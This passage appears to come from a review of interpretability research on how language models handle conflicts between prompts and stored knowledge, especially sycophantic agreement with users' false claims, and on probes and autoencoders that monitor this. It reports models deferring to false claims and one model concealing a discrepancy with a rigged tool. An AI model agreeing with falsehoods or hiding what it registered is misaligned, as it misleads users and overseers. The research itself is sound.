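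Fouilhé and colleagues tracked the competing answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In all four model families they tested, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, the gap between the memory answer and the context answer opened decisively only in the second half of the network. This fits a sequence in which the conflict appears first, then the choice between memory and context, then the answer, but the study did not test the same models as Zhao and colleagues.

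### Memory heads and context heads

Interventions can show which components determine whether the model answers from stored knowledge or from the prompt. In early 2024, Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* that memory heads recall stored knowledge and context heads retrieve information from the prompt, both in the later layers. On their account, the conflict arises where the model combines the outputs of the two. They identified the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along a chosen route through the network. Across eight models, removing context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%.

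The same attention head can support memory on one prompt and the context on another, so weakening the heads that support the context may not reliably reduce deference. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* by removing attention heads from Gemma-2b one at a time and measuring the probability of each answer to questions about capital cities. When the prompt contained a one-sentence falsehood, removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points, so the head seemed to support memory. When a coherent paragraph made the same kind of false claim, removing that head lowered the probability of the false answer by 17 points, so it seemed to support the context. Two of the four heads with the largest effects on the one-sentence prompts reversed in this way.

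A small theoretical model shows how one head can do both jobs. Li, Chen and Tong considered a two-layer transformer that learns to recall facts and to repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of a word. Its second layer has a single head, which handles both tasks. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise copies from the prompt. C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly each of these, once attended to, pushes its own answer. With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model copies. Raising C₄ to 3 brings the right side to about 8.2, and the same head now produces the remembered answer.

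Combining interventions causes further trouble, because removing an early head changes the input to later ones. In Gemma-2b, with a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful single component raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. To avoid this problem, Li, Chen and Tong run the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads on an undisturbed first run and adding scaled copies of them during the second. Averaged over six kinds of fact, this raised Gemma-2b's accuracy against coherent false paragraphs from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 42.4% for the pruning method of Jin and colleagues. The source a model follows can therefore be controlled, even though individual heads don't have fixed roles.

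### Steering between the two sources

Another approach is to edit the residual stream directly. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The rewriting takes the form

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + b′) and h ≈ b + Σ zᵢfᵢ

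where h is the activation, each fᵢ is a direction called a feature, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature. W, b and b′ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For Llama3-8B, the dictionary has 131,072 features for a vector of 4,096 entries, and most features are at zero for any given input. The aim is for each feature to have a single meaning, so that an edit changes one thing at a time.

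The SpARE method sorts conflict prompts by the source the model followed. It keeps the features that best predict which source that was and divides them into context features and memory features. To steer the model towards memory, it subtracts the context features and raises the memory features to their typical strength. For example, if a context feature is at strength 2 and typically reaches 3, SpARE subtracts only 2, because that is all that is present. If a memory feature is at 1 and typically reaches 4, SpARE adds 3. A multiplier then scales the whole edit.

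On NQ-Swap, using SpARE to steer Llama3-8B towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, while steering it towards the context raised the share of context answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also found copying easier to induce than recall. SpARE worked best in the middle layers, where the conflict probe also works best.

When Zhao, Devoto and colleagues steered the model towards memory at layer 15, the conflict probe immediately became less accurate, while steering towards the context made it more accurate. This complicates the idea that the model detects a conflict and then makes a separate choice. The probe may partly measure how strongly the passage influences the computation. The edit may also have happened to overlap with the probe's direction, which would change the probe's output without changing whether the model registers a conflict.

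Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that a single direction can control whether a model answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on prompts containing a false statement, a question and an instruction either to use the context or to ignore it. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 between the two versions of a prompt switched the source the model used. The context answer remained improbable until after layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer. This is better evidence about the order than the probe peaks, because it comes from changing the computation.

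They then learned a direction u of length 1 at layer 16 and set the activation's component along it to a fixed value c:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

For example, setting the component of h = (2, 5) along u = (1, 0) to c = −6 gives (−6, 5) and leaves the other component unchanged. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, c = 6 made the model follow the context and c = −6 made it answer from memory, with no instruction in the prompt. The fine-tuned model answered 83% of questions correctly under both settings, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. With the same direction, the ordinary chat version, which had never been trained on the task, reached 73%. They also found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

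This direction came from explicit instructions, so it may not be what changes when a user says "I believe it is Sydney" and leaves the model to decide. It also controls which source the model uses regardless of that source's merits, so setting it to favor memory would block good corrections too.

### Why a conflict signal does not identify deference

Almost all of these experiments use documents or bare statements of fact rather than a user's opinion. A user's remark may contain only the disputed answer, without the details that a model could check against its memory in a longer passage. Laraspata and colleagues ran the closest test of a bare claim, applying their conflict probes to answers written by other models, some of them false. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5. However, they did not check whether Llama3-8B knew the correct answers, and their material included long dialogues and specialist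 questions from finance and medicine, so many of the false answers may not have contradicted anything the model knew. The result gives no reason to assume that a probe trained on passages will work on users' claims, but it doesn't show that those claims leave no signal.

A model can also register a conflict and still handle it poorly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, conflicts over dates were among the earliest to become readable, yet Llama-3.1-8B answered only 19.5% of those questions correctly. One obstacle was the model's tendency to favor whichever piece of evidence came first. Steering against that tendency on every generated token raised accuracy to 38.7%.

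Even a conflict probe that worked perfectly on users' claims could not distinguish deference from a warranted update, because both begin with a conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends before Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. The model has Argentina stored as the world champions, so a reliable report of the final contradicts its stored knowledge, just as a user's claim that Sydney is Australia's capital does.

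| What happens | Conflict with memory | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| User says Canberra, model agrees | No | Both |
| User says Sydney, model keeps Canberra | Yes | Memory |
| User says Sydney, model switches | Yes | Prompt |
| Reliable report says Spain won, model updates | Yes | Prompt |

A conflict probe would separate the agreement about Canberra from the other cases, and adding a source probe would also pick out the model that kept its answer. Neither probe would distinguish the model that gave in about Sydney from the model that accepted the news about Spain. The strength of the conflict signal may not distinguish them either, because the SpARE edits suggest that it varies with the source the model follows, and both models follow the prompt.

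These two cases differ in how well the prompt supports the new answer, but neither label records that difference. A probe for deference, including sycophantic agreement, therefore needs training or test examples in which the model adopts a claim that contradicts its memory. Only some of those claims should have good support.

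## Testing whether the model registers the error it agrees with

The registered-but-overridden account requires the model to mark the user's claim as wrong while agreeing with it, and a conflict probe can't establish that. Pandey argues that models do this, based on comparing how they process a user's false claim with how they process a false statement that nobody endorses.

In an earlier study, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2024) gave models classification tasks preceded by examples with wrong labels. As Pandey summarizes their result, intermediate layers computed the correct label, and attention heads in late layers then copied the wrong one from the examples. Pandey looks for a similar override when the wrong answer comes from a user's stated belief.

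### The same heads in two tasks

The comparison uses 400 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In the sycophancy task, the user says they believe one of the two answers and asks, "Am I correct?" In the factual task, the prompt asks whether a statement containing one of the answers is true or false. No question appears in both tasks, so a head can't look important in both just because it responds to a particular fact. Pandey ran both tasks on twelve open-weight models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

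For each task, Pandey ranks attention heads by how differently they write to the residual stream when the claim is wrong and when it is right:

importance = ‖W(v⁺ − v⁻)‖

Here v⁺ is the average information a head gathers from earlier tokens when the claim is wrong, v⁻ is the average when the claim is right, and W converts that information into what the head adds to the stream. The bars denote the length of the resulting vector. If a head writes (3, 5) on average for wrong claims and (0, 1) for right ones, the difference is (3, 4) and the head's importance is 5.

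Pandey next took the top heads from each ranking, about as many as the square root of the total, and counted how many appeared in both lists. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list contains 15, and chance would produce about one match. Pandey found 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that involved no judgment of correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. The heads therefore respond to whether a claim is correct, not just to any question about a text.

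The formula measures only the length of the difference, so a head can rank highly in both tasks while writing something different in each. Pandey therefore also compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For the 20 most important heads in each of six models, the average cosine between the two tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. Many of the same heads also ranked highly on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but the direction was almost unrelated to the one for factual errors. The heads seem to take part in several kinds of evaluation and write something specific to each.

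Pandey used path patching, a stricter test, to measure how much each connection between heads, and from heads to the output, contributed to the answer in each task. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between the sycophancy and factual tasks. For Phi-4, which comes from a different company, Pandey compared these two tasks and a third, in which the prompt told the model to lie. The correlations were between 0.988 and 0.995. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey measured only the direct effects of heads on the output, because tracing the connections between heads would have taken too much computing time.

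This is good evidence that models use many of the same mechanisms for both tasks. But the tasks are very similar, because answering a user who asks "Am I correct?" and answering a true-or-false question both require the model to judge a statement. The overlap might be smaller if the user mentioned the false belief in passing and asked about something else.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions only went from 69% to 70%. Zeroing other heads with equally large outputs had much less effect, so the result does not just reflect the amount of activity removed. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

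That conclusion fits the numbers, but it raises a problem for the claim that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong. If they did, and the model relied on that signal, silencing them should have made the model worse at recognizing false statements. Other components may carry the same information and take over in the factual task. Alternatively, the heads may contribute something closer to an objection, which the model needs in order to disagree with a user but not to label a statement false.

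Some of Pandey's other results are compatible with the second explanation. When Pandey translated the shared direction into vocabulary, one end promoted words of rejection, such as "neither" and "none" in Gemma, and the other promoted words such as "yep" and "agreed". Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Gemma-2-27B raised agreement with false claims from 10.5% to 100%. A model that could no longer express disagreement would behave this way even if it still represented every false claim as false. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the altered model also agreed with correct claims, and whether it could still reject a falsehood in other words.

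The effect of silencing the heads also differs between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim before the intervention, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50% before and after. Half of the statements were true, so a model that always answered "true" would also score 50%. Pandey counts this as preserved accuracy, but an intervention can't lower a score that is already at chance, so the Qwen3-8B figures don't show whether the heads matter for factual judgment. Better evidence that accuracy is preserved comes from Gemma-2-2B and from Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%.

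In the largest models, removing the shared heads had little effect on agreement. Replacing the outputs of 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average values changed agreement by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from replacing random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since 57 heads are only about 1% of the total. Copying activations from prompts with correct claims into those heads did shift the answer, as did removing the direction from the whole residual stream. At this size, the shared heads can influence deference, but the model doesn't depend on them.

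### When training reduces sycophancy

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights and differ in their post-training, so Pandey treats them as a natural experiment.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

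Sycophancy fell by about nine-tenths from Llama-3.1 to Llama-3.3, but most of the shared heads remained. Removing the direction also had a larger effect in Llama-3.3, and not only because the newer model had more room to get worse. Even on the log-odds scale, sycophancy rose by about 0.4 in Llama-3.1 and 2.5 in Llama-3.3.

Pandey also ran a controlled version with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred replies corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on the sycophancy task still recognized false statements in the factual task about as well as before, with its AUROC changing by less than 0.03 in both models. Controls trained on shuffled preferences showed almost no change.

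Pandey describes training as masking the circuit without removing it, and warns that sycophancy could return if a prompt restores the old route to agreement. A more favorable reading is that the heads may help a model object to false claims, in which case good training should keep them and make the reply depend on them more. That would explain the larger effect of removing the direction in Llama-3.3.

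### Which prompts the signal came from

To show that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, a researcher has to find the error signal on prompts where the model agreed. Pandey's main measurements (the directions, head rankings and probes) compare wrong claims with right ones regardless of how the model answered, so they don't isolate those prompts.

This matters because most of the models usually resisted. Gemma-2-2B gave way on 28% of false claims, so it corrected the user on about 72 of every 100 false-claim prompts. An error signal with a strength of 1 on all 100 prompts would average 1. A signal with a strength of 1.39 on the 72 prompts where the model objected and zero on the 28 where it agreed would also average about 1. The first case is registered-but-overridden, and the second is blind agreement on the 28 prompts where the model gave way. In Llama-3.3-70B, which gave way on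 only 3.5% of false claims, the prompts where the model agreed have almost no influence on the average.

One of Pandey's analyses does separate prompts where the model resisted from prompts where it gave way, using the logit lens to track the gap in log-odds between them at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B the gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and then shrank to 8.9. Mistral-7B showed a smaller peak close to the end, and in Llama-3.1-70B the gap grew until the last layer. Pandey interprets the peaks as a model favouring the correct answer before an override. But a gap of 20 between two averages can arise whether the model favoured correcting the user, agreeing, or neither on the prompts where it eventually gave in. Separate curves for the two groups would show which of these happened.

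The best evidence for registration comes from Qwen3-8B, the model whose accuracy figures were uninformative. It agreed with every false claim in the test set, so it probably also agreed with almost all the false claims used to train its probe. Even so, the probe learned to distinguish wrong claims from right ones well enough to separate false statements from true ones in the factual task, with an AUROC of 0.85. The model's stated verdicts can't explain this, because they didn't follow the truth in either task. Its activations therefore distinguished false claims from true ones even when it was about to agree.

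It is less clear that the models overrode their own beliefs. A model that says yes to everything isn't responding to the user's view, and the probe might be detecting a slightly weaker tendency to say yes, with a difference too small to change the answer. Pandey also didn't first select questions that each model could answer on its own, so some of the agreement in every model may reflect ignorance.

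The probe results also vary between models. Transfer from the sycophancy task to the factual task reached 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though the two tasks shared 11 of the top 19 heads in that model. Shared heads don't guarantee a signal that works in both tasks. Pandey presents the signal as a research tool and estimates that a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false alarms.

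A direct test would start with questions that pass a filter for stable knowledge, and train a probe on plain true and false statements. It would then compare the probe's scores on false claims the model accepted, false claims it rejected and true claims it accepted. If the model registers the error but overrides it, the accepted falsehoods should score like the rejected ones. If it agrees blindly, they should score like the accepted truths. They should also score like the accepted truths if the user's claim has changed what the model represents as true, so the probe alone could not distinguish the last two explanations.

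### A preference that never forms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, approached the same question by following the answer through the network. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, with and without a user who says, "I believe the right answer is", followed by a randomly chosen wrong option. At each layer they applied the logit lens to obtain a raw score, or logit, for each of the letters A to D, and computed a decision score:

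DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The decision score is 1 for the option the model currently favors most and 0 for the one it favors least. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 5, 7, 3 and 4, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. Logits of 3.1, 3.2, 3.0 and 3.05 give the same scores, so the score shows the relative position of the options but not how strongly the model favors one.

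In Llama-3.1-8B, the decision scores for the correct answer and the wrong one were similar through the first ten layers, whether or not the user had given an opinion. They separated around layers 16 to 19. Without an opinion, the model developed a strong preference for the correct answer. With one, it moved towards the user's answer. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. Halawi and colleagues described a different pattern, in which the model reaches the right answer and then loses it. Despite the word "overridden" in the title, the user's opinion seems to have prevented a strong preference for the correct answer from forming.

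The curves appear to average over all questions, including those where the model didn't defer to the user and those it would have answered wrongly anyway. This average could hide a preference for the correct answer that formed and then collapsed on some questions. The logit lens is also less reliable in early and middle layers, where a model may represent an answer in a form that the final output step can't decode.

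Wang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether these internal changes cause the behavior. They ran Llama with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. Replacing an activation in the first run with the matching one from the second cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap induced agreement. However, they patched layer 32, the model's last layer. By then the activation largely contains the answer, so replacing it will change the reply wherever the preference came from. Patching layers 16 to 19 would have been a better test of the turning point.

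In the seven models they tested, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, it made almost no difference whether users described themselves as beginners or experts, and the models' internal states were nearly the same across levels of expertise. But the frontier models tested by Shapira and colleagues gave far more weight to a professor than to an ordinary user. A model that can't represent who is speaking may defer through a different mechanism from one that can, so there is reason for some caution in applying these results to newer models.

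### How both results can hold

Pandey reports an error signal, while Wang and colleagues report that the correct answer never becomes the model's top choice. These findings are compatible because Pandey's direction separates wrong claims from right ones, whereas the decision score measures which of four letters the model favours. A network can represent one answer as wrong without favouring another, just as a person can be sure that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without having Canberra in mind.

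The arithmetic of the residual stream also allows this. In an imaginary stream with only two entries, the first could determine the lean towards the user's answer and the second could record whether the claim is false. The state (2, 3) would then combine a clear lean towards agreement with a strong error mark. A decision score would depend only on the first entry and a probe for falsity only on the second, so neither result could be inferred from the other. Pandey's direction promotes words such as "none" and "agreed", which don't affect the decision score because it is calculated only from A, B, C and D.

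On this reading, the user's opinion overrides an objection rather than an answer the model had already reached. This is a weaker version of the account inherited from Halawi and colleagues. If the middle layers never held the correct answer, suppressing late layers would not recover it, but strengthening the objection might still help.

The difference in format between the two sets of experiments could also explain the contrast, without any such division. Pandey asks the model directly whether the user is right, which invites it to check the claim. Wang and colleagues mention the user's view and then ask for the letter of an answer, so the model may never check that view. One could decide between these explanations by running a falsity probe and the decision score on the same multiple-choice prompts, keeping only those where the model deferred to the user.

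### Reading the internal state in words

With both methods, a researcher must choose in advance what to look for. Anthropic introduced two techniques in 2026 that instead produce words from an activation, so they could reveal an unvoiced objection without a probe trained to detect it.

The first is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as though it were already in the format of the last layer. The Jacobian lens first translates it. For each layer l, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation there alters the final-layer state at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

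J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by this table of numbers and then applies the model's usual output step, which gives a ranked list of words. Suppose a middle layer stores "wrong" in its first entry, while the last layer reads "wrong" from its second. The logit lens, which skips this multiplication, would misread the activation (3, 0). The Jacobian lens would swap the entries, giving (0, 3), and "wrong" would appear in the list. The list shows words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, across many contexts, even if the model doesn't say them in this one.

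One experiment in the paper resembles deference. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. Immediately after the words naming that option, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model, and when the researchers had written in the preferred option instead. The model seldom voiced the objection. It went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%.

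The same experiment included a factual control, in which the researchers made the model begin its reply with an error, such as a wrong capital city. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" then appeared in the lens, in both the base model and the finished one, but the capitalized "BUT" did not stand out. The model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. It argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time, and that figure includes cases where the error concerned someone else's preference. So the model can object internally and still comply, but in this experiment it did so with preferences and hardly ever with facts. The text supplied by the researchers was also part of the model's own reply, which is a different kind of pressure from a user's belief.

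When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the message. With a standard dose, the words were "safe" and "safely". The base model showed neither pattern. If finished models assess a user's false claim in the same way, the clearest sign that they register the error may appear at the claim itself. Pandey measured at the last token of the prompt, and Wang and colleagues measured at the position of the answer, so both could have missed an assessment that attention heads did not carry forward.

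If the readout shows no objection, that is only weak evidence that the model agreed without registering the error. The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the network and can show only concepts that fit in a single token. It also misses much of a model's routine processing, which the researchers found can influence behavior without the model being able to report it. If agreeing with users is a well-practiced habit, the lens may not show it.

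### Explanations in full sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences where the Jacobian lens produces a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error

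‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the verbalizer learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor. Before this stage, both copies practice on summaries written by another model, which keeps the text readable. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the training objective checks whether a sentence is true, and the explanations often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on general themes than on specifics, and more on claims that recur over several tokens.

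In their nearest case to deference, Claude Opus 4.6 sided with its own knowledge against a false claim. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that answer afterwards. A separate method that traces which internal features influence an output supported this. References to deception and to something being incorrect appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The model seems to have registered a conflict that it concealed in its reply.

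Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether explanations of a model's activations could distinguish a model that knew a user's claim was false from one that was confused. To test a simplified version of this, they showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one question with the square beside a wrong option. They collected 438 cases in which the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and another 438 in which it gave the same wrong answer with or without it. Another model then read the explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the mark had misled Qwen.

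Performance on this test improved early in training and then plateaued. Giving the autoencoder activations from more layers and positions, which helped on most other tests, made no meaningful difference here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. The test only partly addresses their original question, because a model that follows a misleading mark may have trusted it without registering an error. A square that has been right 30 times in a row is also better evidence than a user's bare assertion.

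Errors in such explanations may also be hard to detect, because "the model knows Sydney is wrong" and "the model accepts that Sydney is right" would differ by a single claim in an otherwise identical account. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a scoring model could pick out the true account of an activation. The scoring model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives containing one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. Longer training may not solve this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting behavior but also added more unsupported details. An explanation that mentions a suppressed objection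 is therefore a reason to run a probe or an intervention on that prompt, but can't replace either.

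## Testing whether the model's representation of truth has itself changed

A user's claim could also change what the model represents as true, so that the model no longer represents the claim as false when it agrees. This is plausible because models are supposed to absorb information from the prompt. After reading "the meeting has moved to Tuesday", a model should treat Tuesday as the day of the meeting, and it may process "the capital is Sydney" in the same way. Post-training may encourage this. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) compared versions of OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. Whether an earlier sentence asserted or denied something mattered more in the later layers of the tuned version. They suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment.

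### How a statement moves along a truth direction

To test this account, a researcher first finds a truth direction outside any conversation. Each statement then gets a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is the direction and b is a constant that puts the boundary between true and false at zero. The researcher freezes w and b, places the same statement after a conversation, and computes the score again. Suppose w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has the activation (−2, 1) on its own and (1, 4) after a user has asserted it. Its score rises from −2 to 1, so it has crossed from the false side to the true side.

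The alternative is to fit a new direction on statements that all follow the conversation. Unlike a frozen probe alone, this can show that the model still separates true from false but encodes the difference in another way. That is the case if the old direction fails on these statements and the new one works.

### Reversals over a conversation

The most detailed evidence from frozen probes comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, attached both possible answers to every question, and recorded the residual stream while the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". This let them score both answers, whichever one the model would have given. They summarized the scores as a margin:

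margin = Σ [s(right answer) − s(wrong answer)]

If the probe scores the right answer to a question 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

A very short prompt made the margin negative. In it, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and the model's scripted replies gave wrong answers to two questions. Afterwards, wrong answers to unrelated science questions scored as more factual than right ones. The direction may therefore have tracked whichever answer suited the situation, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, labeled by whether they were actually true, and fitted a new direction that worked with or without the prompt. *Stress-Testing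 LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) takes a similar precaution by including training questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to answer wrongly.

The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each, right answers to questions about the topic scored below wrong ones, while right answers to general factual questions mostly still scored higher. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra result is easier to interpret, because the "factual" answer to a question such as whether a model has subjective experiences is open to dispute.

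The reversal appeared at about layers 24 to 26, where factuality first became reliably readable, and persisted through the later layers. It was similar whether Gemma had written its own side of the consciousness conversation or the researchers had replayed another model's words. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so there was no baseline for testing it further.

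These conversations put far more pressure on the model than a user who says once that Australia's capital is Sydney. By the end of the chakra script, several of the model's own turns had contained the false claims. The study also covered only a few conversations, and asking the test question may have altered the representation.

### What ordinary context does to the direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied shorter and more ordinary contexts, such as fact-checking articles and film synopses. They instructed models to support or refute a statement, so that one completion was true and the other false. The truth vector v for that statement is the activation just before the true completion minus the activation just before the false one. They computed it with context (v_c) and without (v_n), then compared the two:

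θ = arccos[ v_c · v_n / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖) ]

relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

The angle θ measures how far the context turns the vector, and a relative magnitude above 1 means true and false completions lie further apart than before. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. In later layers, the angle either leveled off or grew again.

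Passages that contradicted parametric knowledge consistently turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random or mismatched text. Context also tended to increase the separation between true and false. In the same layer, the relative magnitude was 1.20 for contradicting passages and 1.34 for agreeing ones.

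A larger angle between v_n and v_c reverses the order of true and false only if it exceeds 90 degrees. For example, if v_n is (1, 0) and v_c is (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 2. A probe along (1, 0) would still separate true from false exactly as well as before, because the context has only added a difference along another axis. The vector for a single statement also mixes truth with the side the model has been told to take, so part of the rotation may come from how the model prepares to support or refute something.

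Even text with no bearing on a statement can move its score. Schouten and colleagues gave models a question with premises and a possible answer, which they call the hypothesis. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the hypothesis is that its shortest days come in June. The premise effect is the change in the probe's probability for the hypothesis when the premises appear:

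PE = p(hypothesis after premises) − p(hypothesis alone)

The researchers then replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences and divided the size of the resulting shift by the premise effect. A ratio of 0 means that irrelevant text does not change the probe's output, and a ratio of 1 means that it changes the output as much as real premises do. For Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without premises classified 93% of hypotheses correctly, but its ratios were 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. Training another probe with the premises included reduced the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

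If the score for "Sydney" rises after a user's claim, some of the rise may be unrelated to what the user said, so a researcher should run the same test with an irrelevant remark of similar length.

### Whether one direction covers sycophancy

A frozen probe also works only if a direction found on plain facts applies to the model's sycophantic answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but the probes performed close to chance on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

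To collect those answers, they asked the model science and mathematics questions with no other context, then asked again after a user had given a biography claiming expertise and stated an answer. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own. Each pair had the same question and biography but different stated answers.

An AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the model's representation of truth changed, that the model agreed blindly, or that the probe doesn't carry over to this kind of answer. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it detected the sycophantic answers well, so the model's activations differ between switched and kept answers. This doesn't establish that the activations represent the switched answers as false, since the probe could use any consistent difference between the paired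 cases. Some of the switches may also have been reasonable, because the users claimed credentials such as a PhD in mathematics.

They conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, from some that work everywhere to others that work for one kind of statement. A failed transfer between two probes does not show that a shared direction is missing, because training on one kind of data may pick out a narrower one. To predict when a probe would transfer, they compared directions using

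cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ records how much the test activations vary along each axis and how those variations are related. Take w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation, the weighted cosine is about 0.998 and the two probes give almost identical rankings. The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

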